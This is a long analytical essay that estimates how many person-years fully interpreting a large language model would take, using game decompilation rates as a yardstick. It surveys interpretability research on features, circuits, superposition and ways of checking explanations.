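The feature is a natural first choice of unit for a network. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues looked for features in Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a long list, called a dictionary. Each entry is a candidate feature. One, for example, responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The largest dictionary had about 34 million entries.

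If each entry took as much work as one function of Snowboard Kids, the whole dictionary would take one person 34,000,000 / 25.5, or about 1.33 million, days, which is about 3,600 years. At the slower rate of Snowboard Kids 2, it would take about 18,500 years. Finishing in five years would take about 730 people working as fast as Lewis did with his agents on Snowboard Kids, or 73 people working ten times as fast.

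About 65 percent of the entries were dead, meaning they never became active on a sample of 10 million tokens. The remaining 11.7 million would take about 1,260 years. But an entry that responds to something very rare could look dead in a sample of that size.

The count also depends on how large a dictionary the researchers decide to train. Templeton and colleagues trained three:

| Entries in the dictionary | Share dead | Live entries |
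|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The number of live entries was still rising at the largest dictionary size. All three dictionaries cover a single point halfway through the model, and the researchers think the model probably has orders of magnitude more features than the dictionaries contain. If it has a hundred times as many features as there are live entries, the estimate rises to 126,000 years.

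*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* gives a rough theoretical estimate of how many things, or features, Sonnet can represent. It cites work suggesting that this number grows with the square of the width of a model's residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Anthropic hasn't published Sonnet's width, so the paper guesses that Sonnet is about the size of Llama 70B, an open model with a width of about 8,200. That gives 67 million features. If Sonnet is as wide as GPT-3 (12,288), the same rule gives 151 million.

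### Other things to count

Features are only one possible unit. The table applies the faster rate to a model built like Llama 70B, whose design is public, and uses Sonnet's live features for comparison.

| Unit | Number | Time at 25.5 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 80 | 3 days |
| Attention heads | 5,120 | 7 months |
| Neurons | 2.3 million | 250 years |
| Live features at one point in Sonnet | 11.7 million | 1,260 years |
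| Parameters | 70 billion | 7.5 million years |

Explaining a layer would take longer than decompiling a small function, and a single parameter needs much less work than a function. Every row would give the same answer if labour per unit were exactly proportional to unit size, but nobody knows how many parameters take as much work to understand as one function.

A parameter may be more like a machine instruction. Reverse engineering of the first Touhou game covered an estimated 13 to 104 instructions an hour, without agents. At those rates, 70 billion parameters would take between 370,000 and 3 million person-years.

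Estimates based on circuits are much lower. Gao wrote that a person can often fully understand one with a day's work, at least in models trained to be easier to interpret. At 225 working days a year, 10,000 circuits would take 44 person-years and a million would take 4,400. But it is hard to decide how many circuits there are. Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The features that mattered most for the answer concerned Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. When they asked about his team's biggest rival instead, the Bryant and Lakers features still mattered, along with features for rivalry, but those for California and Los Angeles had little effect. One could call this two circuits, one circuit for facts about Bryant, or several smaller circuits that the model combines as needed. The researchers describe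 the example as somewhat cherry-picked, and most prompts probably divide up less neatly.

The function is a sensible unit for a program because a programmer chose where it begins and ends, and a disassembler can usually find those boundaries with little human labour. Networks have no equivalent unit. Sharkey and colleagues argue that neurons, heads and layers are all poor units, since single neurons and heads respond to several unrelated things and some representations seem to span layers. Features may be better, but Templeton and colleagues estimate that finding all of them in every layer with their method would take much more computing than training the model did. The formula does not include this computing.

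No unit is better justified than the others, and the choice of unit changes the estimate by several orders of magnitude. The figure of 3,600 years is one example from that range, and there is little reason to treat it as the middle.

### Reuse, interactions and rare features

Repeated structure reduces the work. Sonnet has features for Rwanda, Canada, Belgium and Iceland, and someone who has worked out how the model uses one of these should work out the others much faster. If, to use invented numbers, features came in families of ten and each later member took a tenth of the work of the first, the average work per feature would fall to 19 percent of the original and the total from 3,600 years to about 690. Lewis's rates already include some reuse, because his agents copied library code and learned from similar functions, so only reuse beyond that would lower the estimate.

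Interactions raise the cost. If a researcher can't explain a unit without checking how it affects others, labour grows faster than the number of units. One way to show this is to raise the number of units, *N*, to a power *b*:

```
days = 84 × (N / 2,145)^b
```

For 2,145 functions this gives Lewis's 84 days whatever the value of *b*. For 34 million features, the value matters a great deal:

| b | Years for one person |
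|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,400 |
| 1.0 | 3,600 |
| 1.1 | 9,600 |
| 1.2 | 25,000 |
| 1.5 | 460,000 |
| 2.0 | 58 million |

A value below 1 means that reuse outweighs interactions. A value of 2 would roughly mean checking every pair, which is probably far too pessimistic. On average, fewer than 300 of the dictionary's entries are active on a token, so a typical token involves at most about 45,000 of the 69 trillion possible pairs of live entries. But different tokens activate different combinations of features, and attention lets features at one position affect later positions.

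The game records don't help much in choosing *b*. Programmers match functions mostly one at a time, so the labour of matching should grow roughly in proportion to the number of functions, but the labour of understanding how the functions work together may grow at a different rate.

The last few percent of a project also go more slowly than the rest. When Lewis let Claude keep trying the harder functions of Snowboard Kids 2, 85 percent of its successes came within 28 attempts, but one function took 87. Because both game projects are finished, their average rates already include this slow ending. A rate taken from a half-finished project would be too optimistic.

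The slow ending may be much longer for a network. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts need a larger dictionary before they get their own features. A team would therefore need more and more computing to find features that matter less and less often. The team couldn't safely stop early, given Olah's worry about rarely active parts.

### How late a plan can run

Any schedule based on these sums would be a plan for a large software project, and such projects sometimes far exceed their planned cost and time. The British tables for IT projects were not based on a distribution of overruns, but Flyvbjerg and several colleagues have since compiled one. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2013), in *Why Your IT Project Might Be Riskier Than You Think*, found an average cost overrun of 27 percent among 1,471 projects, but one project in six went over budget by an average of 200 percent and over schedule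 by almost 70 percent.

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014. The median project cost what its planners had estimated, but the mean cost was 1.8 times the estimate. The largest ratio was 280, for a job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

This is a fat-tailed distribution, in which extreme results are rare but much more common than a bell curve predicts. For 158 of the projects the researchers also had records of effort, the nearest thing to labour. Their fit to the tail starts at 1.49 times the estimated effort, and from there the chance of exceeding *x* times the estimate is:

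```
P(ratio > x, given ratio > 1.49) = (x / 1.49)^−1.6
```

Among projects that take more than 1.49 times their estimated effort, about one in seven takes more than five times the estimate, and about one in twenty takes more than ten times. Extreme overruns are rarer for schedules. Among projects that run more than 8 percent late, about 3 percent take more than five times as long as planned.

The true tails are probably fatter, because the data leave out cancelled projects and only 29 of the 367 firms approached agreed to take part. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 types of project and found that IT had the fattest tail for costs, so fat that the fitted distribution has no finite mean. The average of past overruns would then tend to keep rising as more projects were added, so it would be useless as an allowance for the next one. Percival's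 *When IT Projects Go Wild* reports that only 18 percent of IT projects in the data went more than 50 percent over budget, but those that did overran by 453 percent on average.

Interactions may be the cause here too. The 2022 team simulated a system of 300 components in which one randomly chosen component overran and passed its overrun on to every component that depended on it. About half the components had no dependents, but one had 75. Across 5,000 runs, the total overruns fitted a power law, even though the initial overruns were spread evenly across their range. The researchers built in the highly connected component, so the simulation shows a possible mechanism but doesn't establish that it caused the real overruns.

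Since the median project was on budget, a forecaster should leave the middle of the range roughly where it is and stretch the upper end, perhaps to ten times the estimate, instead of multiplying the whole estimate by a large factor. Even a tenfold increase is small compared with the differences between units.

### Faster workers and newer models

The formula assumes a constant speed-up, but tools improved quickly during the projects it draws on. Suppose instead that speed starts at Lewis's level and doubles every year. After *T* years, each person has done (2^*T* − 1) / ln 2 years of work at the original speed. One person would finish the 3,600 years of work in about 11.3 years, and a hundred people would finish in 4.7. The 7.5 million years for parameters would take one person about 22 years. Using parameters as the unit therefore multiplies the labour by about 2,000 but delays one person's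 finishing date by only about 11 years.

A yearly doubling is slower than the fivefold gain between Lewis's two games, though part of that gain came from his experience. Doubling every year for 22 years would make the work more than 4 million times faster, which is possible only if agents take over every part of it. If people always had to do 5 percent of the original work themselves, the speed-up could never exceed 20-fold, and the 3,600 person-years could never fall below 180.

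Frontier models also keep changing, while Nintendo 64 games have stayed the same since the 1990s. Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet in March 2024, and by the summer of 2026 Heumann's agents were running mostly on Sonnet 5. An explanation of an old model is useful for a new one only to the extent that the two work the same way.

Even if every old explanation carried over, a growing model would add new work. If the number of units also doubled every year, matching the growth in the workers' speed, a hundred people would never catch up. Catching up would take at least 2,500 people, because each year's new units would require roughly 0.69 times the original 3,600 years of work.

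A forecaster can avoid this by asking how long it will take to understand one named model. That is easier to estimate, but people may have stopped using the model by the time the work is done.

### How many agents would close the gap

To finish a project of the original size in five years, the number of workers multiplied by the speed-up must reach 730. Running 730 copies of Lewis's setup could achieve this. Lewis ran agents in three parallel copies of the code while working on Snowboard Kids 2. If he did the same for Snowboard Kids, the 730 setups would use about 2,200 agents in total.

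A second estimate uses the token count from Heumann's shooter. The project used 600 to 700 billion tokens in three months, and TechSpot counts 17 agents. If the game has 20,000 functions, which is a guess, each function took about 32 million tokens, and each agent completed about 13 functions a day. At that pace, getting through 34 million features in five years would take about 1,500 agents and 1.1 quadrillion tokens. Tom's Hardware puts the game's cost without subscriptions at $200,000 to $250,000, which scales up to between $340 million and $425 million. If the game has only 10,000 functions, the estimated number of agents, token count and cost all double.

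That is a lot of money, but a large AI company could afford it. Finding enough experts could be harder. Experts intervened in about 4.8 percent of the matching commits for Snowboard Kids, and the same share of 34 million features is 1.6 million. At an hour per feature, that would keep 180 experts busy for the five years.

All of this assumes that agents can test an explanation of a feature as reliably as they can test a decompiled function. *Matching Decompilation as a Verifier-Guided Task for Human-Centered Coding Agents* describes a system that accepts a change only if the measured match improves, and human maintainers still review the code.

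Without such a test, the estimate would be much lower. Before Heumann's team had its test, four agents got through about 80 percent of the game in a month, but much of their code was wrong. On the same guess of 20,000 functions, each agent got through 133 functions a day, and at that pace 140 agents could cover the whole dictionary in five years.

Giving each feature only a short label would take even fewer tokens. Templeton and colleagues had a language model write these labels and compared them to variable names. At an assumed 10,000 tokens per label, 34 million labels would take 340 billion tokens, about half of what the shooter took. But a label describes roughly what a feature responds to and doesn't explain what the model does with it.

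Even with an exact test, the shooter ended with 83 percent of its functions matched. If the same percentage of the dictionary's features were explained, about 5.8 million would still lack a confirmed explanation, which is far too many to know what the model will never do.

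## Whether a neural network contains anything like source code

The estimate of 3,600 years assumes that every feature in Sonnet's dictionary has an explanation to find, just as every function in a game has matching C code. This is a safe assumption for a game because a programmer wrote that code. According to *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (2026), compilers drop or scramble names, comments, most type information, and the structure of loops and conditions. A decompiler tries to restore this information, which a trained network never had.

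This history doesn't settle the question, because programmers wrote some early games directly in assembly and people can still describe those games in C. The forecast depends on whether a network has a description that people can understand, that reproduces what the network does, and that is short enough for a team to work with.

### Olah's correspondences

Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note from June 2022, matches the parts of a program with the parts of a network:

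| Program | Network | How well the match holds |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Architecture | Well |
| Memory | Activations | Well |
| Binary | Parameters | Partly |
| Variable | Neuron or feature direction | Only sometimes |

The architecture is the fixed sequence of multiplications and additions that turns an input into an output. It can run many sets of parameters, just as a processor can run many binaries. It has only a few kinds of operation, all known to the developer. Activations are like memory in that a researcher can stop the calculation at any point and read every number.

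A network's parameters completely determine what it does, just as a binary determines what a program does. Olah's case for interpretability depends on this. Nobody can understand a program by trying every possible input, but its code is a far smaller description of the same behaviour, and so are a network's parameters. But a processor runs only part of a binary at a time, so an analyst studying one behaviour can skip the code that doesn't run during it. Most networks use nearly all their parameters on every input, though some are divided into parts and use only some of them for each input.

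An instruction is also easier to interpret by itself than a parameter is. The instruction `sub eax, esi` subtracts one number from another, whatever the numbers stand for. A parameter sets how strongly one activation affects another, which means little without knowing what both activations represent. Most interpretability methods therefore run the network on examples, as *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out. In that paper, language models instead get a network's weights as text and can't run the network, which is closer to reading a program.

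Olah considers the match between variables and features the most important. A line like `y = x + 5` is meaningless to a reader who doesn't know what `x` and `y` are. In a program's memory, most bytes hold a single thing, partly because processors are built to handle bytes. The simple function at the end of each neuron can similarly make each feature more likely to get its own neuron, but many neurons still respond to several unrelated things. The residual stream has no natural units. Rotating all the numbers in it and adjusting the surrounding parameters to compensate would give a network with the same outputs but different activations. Olah thinks a program written as one giant function would be difficult to understand, but calls the prospect of one whose memory doesn't divide into meaningful variables "terrifying".

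### An algorithm that nobody wrote

The clearest evidence that training can produce something like a program comes from a very small network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The network adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. It saw only 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs in training but learned to answer almost all the others too. Its dimensions imply roughly 227,000 parameters. The researchers found that they carry out this procedure:

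1. The network turns each number into a position on a circle. It does this for several frequencies. At frequency *k*, each step of 1 is a turn of *w* = 2π*k*/113, so the number *a* becomes cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). Adding 113 makes a whole number of turns, so the subtraction takes care of itself.
2. It combines the positions of *a* and *b* into the position of *a* + *b*, using two trigonometric identities:

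```
cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)
```

3. It scores each possible answer *c* with a third identity. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is right:

```
cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)
```

4. It adds up the scores from five frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

One frequency wouldn't be reliable, because some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. Here are the scores for 100 + 50 if all five frequencies have equal weight:

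| Frequency | Score for 37 (right) | Score for 45 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

At frequency 14 the two answers are nearly tied, but the other frequencies separate them. When the researchers removed these five frequencies from the network, its answers became no better than chance. Removing all the others instead improved its answers slightly.

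The program `(a + b) % 113` is a behavioural rewrite of the network. It gives the same answers and is much shorter, but unlike the four steps, it doesn't describe how the network gets the answers.

The same task doesn't always produce the same mechanism. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) showed that the clock procedure is a special case of a more general one, which networks also use for tasks such as combining two rearrangements of five objects. All their networks used the general procedure, but the equivalents of the five frequencies varied from one training run to the next. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier work found changing the training settings could produce qualitatively different mechanisms. Someone who has explained one network would therefore find the next one easier, but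 would still have to examine it.

Finding the structure can also depend on knowing the right mathematics. Networks learn modular multiplication too, but they seemed to use every frequency at once, and researchers took this as a sign of a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this apparent complexity came from the method of analysis. With a modulus of 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so one can multiply by adding exponents. Since 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴, their product is 3⁷, which equals 3 modulo 7. When the analysis orders the numbers by their exponents, it shows that the network is adding the exponents, again with only a few frequencies.

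A network that looks incomprehensible may therefore still have a simple description. But in both cases, mathematicians had worked out the relevant theory long before. The researchers also knew exactly what task the network performed, whereas nobody has a list of all the tasks a frontier model performs.

### Decompiling transformers

Researchers can test decompilation on networks that do have source code. *Tracr* (2023) is a compiler that turns programs in a small language called RASP into transformers. RASP's operations correspond to what the parts of a transformer can do, such as looking up earlier positions in a text.

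Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them into transformers, and trained another transformer to recover the programs from the weights. On 1,000 new programs, it recovered 26 percent exactly, and 73 percent of its outputs did the same thing as the original. One of its outputs took the absolute value of a number where the original replaced negative numbers with zero, which made no difference because the number was never negative.

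The decompiler had about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiled. At that ratio, a decompiler for a 70-billion-parameter model would need 70 trillion. Compiled weights are also mostly zeros arranged in neat patterns, unlike trained weights. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a newer collection of 86 compiled programs whose weights are meant to be more realistic. But even perfect results on compiled networks would show only that the tools work on networks that contain a program.

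In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) did the harder experiment of decompiling small transformers that they had trained in the ordinary way. Their method first rewrites the network as a program in a version of RASP. The rewrite is exact if a certain normalising step can be simplified, but the program's size grows exponentially with the number of layers. The method then deletes the parts of the program that have little effect on the output and, where possible, replaces learned tables of numbers with simple named operations. They count a decompilation as successful if the program agrees with the network on at least 90 percent of inputs, which is a much looser test than a byte-for-byte match.

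For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, the first program had 16,201,616 lines and the final one had three. The three-line program calculates each character's share of the string, uses the shares as scores, and picks the character with the highest score.

The researchers trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 characters and then tried them on inputs of up to 150. Some networks still worked on the longer inputs and others didn't:

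| Type of task | Works on longer inputs | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, such as sorting | Yes | 8 of 8 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | Yes | 9 of 14 |
| Algorithmic | No | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages | No | 0 of 3 |

This is the best evidence so far that ordinary training can produce short programs, and it also suggests when training doesn't. A network that has learned a general rule often has a short description, but one that has learned a collection of shortcuts may not, at least in RASP. A frontier model presumably contains both general rules and shortcuts. The researchers think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple RASP program, because its training data is so varied, but that it might contain small programs for particular tasks.

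Features overlap in ordinary transformers, which makes it hard to extract a formula for each part. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, avoided part of this difficulty by redesigning the transformer. Their version keeps every variable in its own place and learns to pick its inputs one at a time. An automatic search then finds a formula for each part and assembles the formulas into Python code.

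### Circuits in language models

Language models have to learn far more than one algorithm. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The model nearly always gives the name that appears once, here "Mary", a higher probability than the repeated name. A short procedure is enough to do this: find the names, drop any that appear twice, and output the one that's left.

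The circuit the researchers found roughly follows that procedure, but it uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" is repeated, others turn attention away from it, and others copy "Mary" to the output. The circuit also includes two negative heads and a backup group that compensates if the researchers switch off the heads that copy the name. The explanation leaves out the MLPs, although the model can't do the task if all of them after the first layer are switched off. So the procedure can be stated in one sentence, but its implementation involves many components, and the researchers hadn't accounted for all of it.

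Three years later, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got smaller circuits by changing how the model was trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving as few as one in a thousand nonzero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models at the same level of performance on a set of simple Python tasks.

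In one of these tasks, the model must close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Gao's estimate of a day's work per circuit matches the time the researchers spent on three circuits, which they chose because they seemed simple.

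They also used an explanation to predict a mistake. Their model determines how to close a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, so a very long list should dilute the signal. In tests, the model closed long nested lists incorrectly, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a new failure is good evidence of working understanding, and this understanding also applied to models that nobody had trained to be interpretable.

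In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao compares the two approaches on behaviour of roughly similar complexity. The sparse model uses half a dozen channels (single numbers that a head reads or writes) and neurons, while GPT-2 small uses more than two dozen heads of 64 channels each. But the team built its sparse models to be interpretable, as if a game's developer had rewritten the game in a simpler style before anyone tried to decompile it. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, so the team doesn't expect to train a frontier model this way or to use the method to interpret one fully.

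Even in the sparse model, most weights remain unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time, recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. Counting only rules that held up on new text, they found reliable rules for 15 percent of the nonzero weights they sampled from OpenAI's sparse model, compared with 0.4 percent in Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model. For two models with the same architecture, the figures were 9.6 percent with sparse training and 1.5 percent without. The rules describe when a weight matters but don't explain what it does.

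Larger parts of ordinary models can be easier to describe. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) used a language model to write a Python program imitating each attention head in four models, the largest with about 3 billion parameters. The 1,664 programs cost about $150 in all. In three of the models, replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16 percent on average. However, the programs reproduce only which parts of the text a head takes information from, not what it does with that information. The researchers also began with the heads that the programs imitated best, and in one model deleting those heads did no more harm than replacing them.

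These results make the low share for single weights less discouraging. In an ordinary network, a single weight may be the wrong unit, like a single byte from the middle of an instruction. But nobody has yet found a unit that accounts for a whole language model.

### Several features in the same place

Superposition, in which several features share the same neurons at the same time, is probably the main reason ordinary networks are hard to divide up. Several variables in a program can also share a register, but they do so at different times, so a decompiler can separate them by following each value from where the program sets it to where it uses it.

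Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this with a tiny network that has to store five features in two numbers and then recover them. Two numbers describe a point on a flat surface, so each feature gets a direction on that surface. What the network learned depended on how often the features were present:

- If they were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three.
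- If each was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs pointing in opposite directions.
- If each was absent 90 percent of the time, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

The pentagon works only if features are rarely present together. Call the features A to E, going round the pentagon, and suppose they all have equal strength. To read a feature, the network measures how far the stored point lies in that feature's direction:

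| Feature | Reading when only A is present | Reading when A and C are present |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.50 |

If the network ignores readings below about a third, it reads A correctly when A is alone. When A and C are both present, it misses both and reports B, which isn't there. Such mistakes do little harm to the network's overall performance if that combination is very rare, but a researcher looking for rare and dangerous behaviour can't ignore them so easily.

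A network with more dimensions can pack features much more tightly, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. This makes it hard to say how many features a large model has, let alone find them all. It also adds to the work of finding a network's representations, which Yona named in Neel Nanda's notes as a big difference from software. That work can be hard even without superposition. Researchers missed the multiplication network's simple algorithm until they arranged the inputs in the right order.

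Elhage and colleagues suggest that a network with superposition may be a noisy imitation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron and each neuron has few connections. If they are right, that larger network would be the closest thing to source code that a model has. It would be easier to read than the real network but much larger, whereas source code is usually both easier to read and shorter than the machine code it compiles to. Their evidence comes from toy models, and they say it is very unclear how far it applies to real ones.

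### A terabyte and a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that a large model has a usable description at all. Their argument in AI Frontiers can be set out in steps:

1. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes.
2. People can only work with a short explanation, ideally one that fits in short-term memory.
3. If a paragraph could capture what a model does, the model could probably be made far smaller and more efficient, and nobody would have needed such a complex system.
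4. A short explanation that captures only the main patterns leaves out the edge cases, which is often where the risks are.
5. So no explanation is likely to be both short enough to use and complete enough for safety.

To support the third step, they quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were any "simple rules" for spotting a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved long ago.

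The second step is too demanding. Nobody understands an operating system from a paragraph, and an explanation can be much longer than a kilobyte while still being much shorter than a terabyte. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day reads about 0.7 megabytes of text a day. At that speed, an explanation a thousandth the size of a one-terabyte model would take about six person-years to read. A team could read that much, although understanding it would take much longer. Olah makes a similar point when he says that people often understand very large binaries, such as compiled operating systems. But he gives no example of this, and most people who understand an operating system have its source code.

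The third step is partly right. A three-line description could replace the network that finds the most frequent character. But the example also shows that training can produce a network far larger than its task requires, so a model's size is weak evidence that its behaviour is equally complex. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves note that models often behave much the same with whole layers removed.

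A short explanation can also be useful without containing enough detail to rebuild the model. "This feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge" is useful because the reader already knows what the bridge looks like and where it is. A program that replaced the feature would need all of that spelled out. Hinton's remark shows that a pedestrian detector has no simple replacement, but people may still be able to describe some of its parts. These descriptions are vague about borderline cases, though, such as a drawing of a similar bridge.

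The fourth step is the hardest to answer for anyone who wants to know what a model will never do. Gao and colleagues concede that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". One possible answer is that much of a model's size comes from facts and exceptions that nobody needs to hold in mind. Games also contain a lot of data, such as pictures and sounds, which programmers extract with tools instead of writing C for it. If 99 percent of a model consisted of facts that a tool could list and search, a team would only have to explain the mechanism in the other 1 percent. But games usually store their data separately from their code, in formats that people can work out once and reuse. In a network, the same parameters may hold a fact and take part in a calculation, and nobody has shown how to separate the two across a whole model.

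## Whether an explanation of a network can be checked

A programmer can compile a decompiled function and find out within seconds whether it matches the original. Heumann's project went wrong for a month without such a test. An explanation of a network is usually a few sentences or a diagram, which no compiler can turn back into parameters.

Researchers can still test what an explanation predicts. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao proposes metrics based on two ideas. One is to replace a network's activations with those the explanation predicts. The other is causal scrubbing, which swaps activations that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right.

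### Replacing activations with predictions

Take the explanation that a feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The first test goes like this:

1. A person or another model reads a text and uses only the explanation to predict how active the feature will be at each word.
2. The researcher runs the network on the same text, but puts the predicted activations in place of the real ones.
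3. The researcher compares the network's loss (its average error at predicting text) with its normal loss and with its loss when the feature is switched off.

Suppose the loss is normally 3.00, rises to 3.10 without the feature, and is 3.02 with the predicted activations. The explanation then recovers 0.08 of the 0.10 by which the feature reduces the loss, or 80 percent.

It is hard to say whether a score of 80 percent is good enough. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim of the field as finding algorithms that are "faithful simplifications" of a network, and a simplification leaves something out. The score is also an average, so it barely changes if an explanation is badly wrong about one text in 100,000.

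The test gets harder as researchers replace more of the network at once, because each part then receives slightly wrong inputs. When Hayes and colleagues replaced just a quarter of their models' attention heads with programs, the models became noticeably worse at predicting text.

Gao reports that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest metrics, but this is hard to check because the post doesn't list them. Such a score would explain why researchers use weaker metrics, since they need a test that can show progress. Gao's own team tests its circuits in weight-sparse transformers by holding everything outside the circuit at its average activation, which Gao admits is weaker than full causal scrubbing. Few people also want to write a paper that meets a stricter standard, because the resulting circuit may look no more impressive than earlier ones.

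### Swapping activations that should be interchangeable

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) uses the example of a small network that takes three numbers and outputs yes or no. Components A, B and C read the numbers, and D combines their results. Someone claims that A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks whether the second is, and D outputs yes if either is. According to this claim, C and the third number don't affect the output.

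To test the claim on the input (5, 6, 7), a researcher would do the following:

1. Run the network on another input whose first number is also above 3, such as (8, 0, 4), and copy A's activation from that run.
2. Copy B's activation from a run on an input whose second number is above 3, such as (1, 9, 2).
3. Copy C's activation from a run on any input at all.
4. Let D compute an answer from these borrowed activations.
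5. Repeat this for many inputs and see how much worse the answers are than usual.

If A actually checks whether the first number is odd, replacing 5 with 8 will disrupt the network and lower the score. In a deeper network, the researcher applies the same rule to the components that feed A, and so on back to the input.

Redwood Research tested explanations of a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. An explanation that identified the three attention heads that matter and described how two of them work recovered 88 percent of the network's performance. One that described only how the third works recovered 84 percent, and one that described all three recovered 72 percent. The team also tested a popular account of how a two-layer language model continues a repeated phrase. The simple version recovered only 35 percent, and the team had to add several pathways to reach 86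 percent.

The more specific an explanation is, the more swaps it permits and the lower it tends to score. The claim that every part of the network matters in every detail permits no swaps, so it would score 100 percent without explaining anything. A matching decompilation can't be vague in this way, because a vague description won't compile.

Wrong explanations can also pass. Suppose a network is trained on the earlier function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, but it learns badly and just outputs its first input, which is right half the time. If somebody claimed that it outputs the second, causal scrubbing would replace the first input at random, and the network would still be right half the time. Its average score wouldn't change, so the false explanation would look perfect. Checking the four possible inputs separately would expose the error, but a language model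 has too many possible inputs for that. The method also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the test data. This resembles the naming problem in decompilation, where code that calls a shield's strength `health` still matches.

Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later wrote that its main contribution was negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability research within months. He said few others had built on it, probably because it is fairly annoying to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and the field isn't very focused on checking whether explanations are faithful. He thinks the explanations really are bad, and doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy network. Another commenter replied that some explanations of toy networks do hold up, including the one for modular addition.

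### Ten parameters and forty bits

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tests an explanation of a network by whether someone can use it to work out how well the network performs without running it. In January 2026, ARC released a collection of tiny networks to try this on, each with between 8 and 1,408 parameters and trained to do a simple task. ARC's *AlgZoo* argues that researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding huge models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones.

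ARC has spent the most time on networks that read a list of numbers and pick the position of the second-largest:

| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Length of list | Accuracy | Does ARC understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Yes |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | No |

With two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. ARC worked out a set of weights for the ten-parameter network that always gives the right answer. If the numbers are `x0` and `x1`, and `p` and `q` are the two neurons, that version does this:

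```
after x0:   p = max(0, x0)            q = max(0, −x0)
after x1:   P = max(0, x1 − p + q)    Q = max(0, p − q − x1)

score for first position  = P − Q
score for second position = Q − P
```

Since `p − q` always equals `x0`, the first position's score is `x1 − x0`. For the numbers 3 and 5, the scores are 2 and −2, so the network picks the first position, which holds the 3.

The trained network has the same structure but untidy weights. Depending on which neurons are active, it follows one of six formulas, all of this form:

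```
second score − first score = a0·x0 − a1·x1      (a0 and a1 positive)
```

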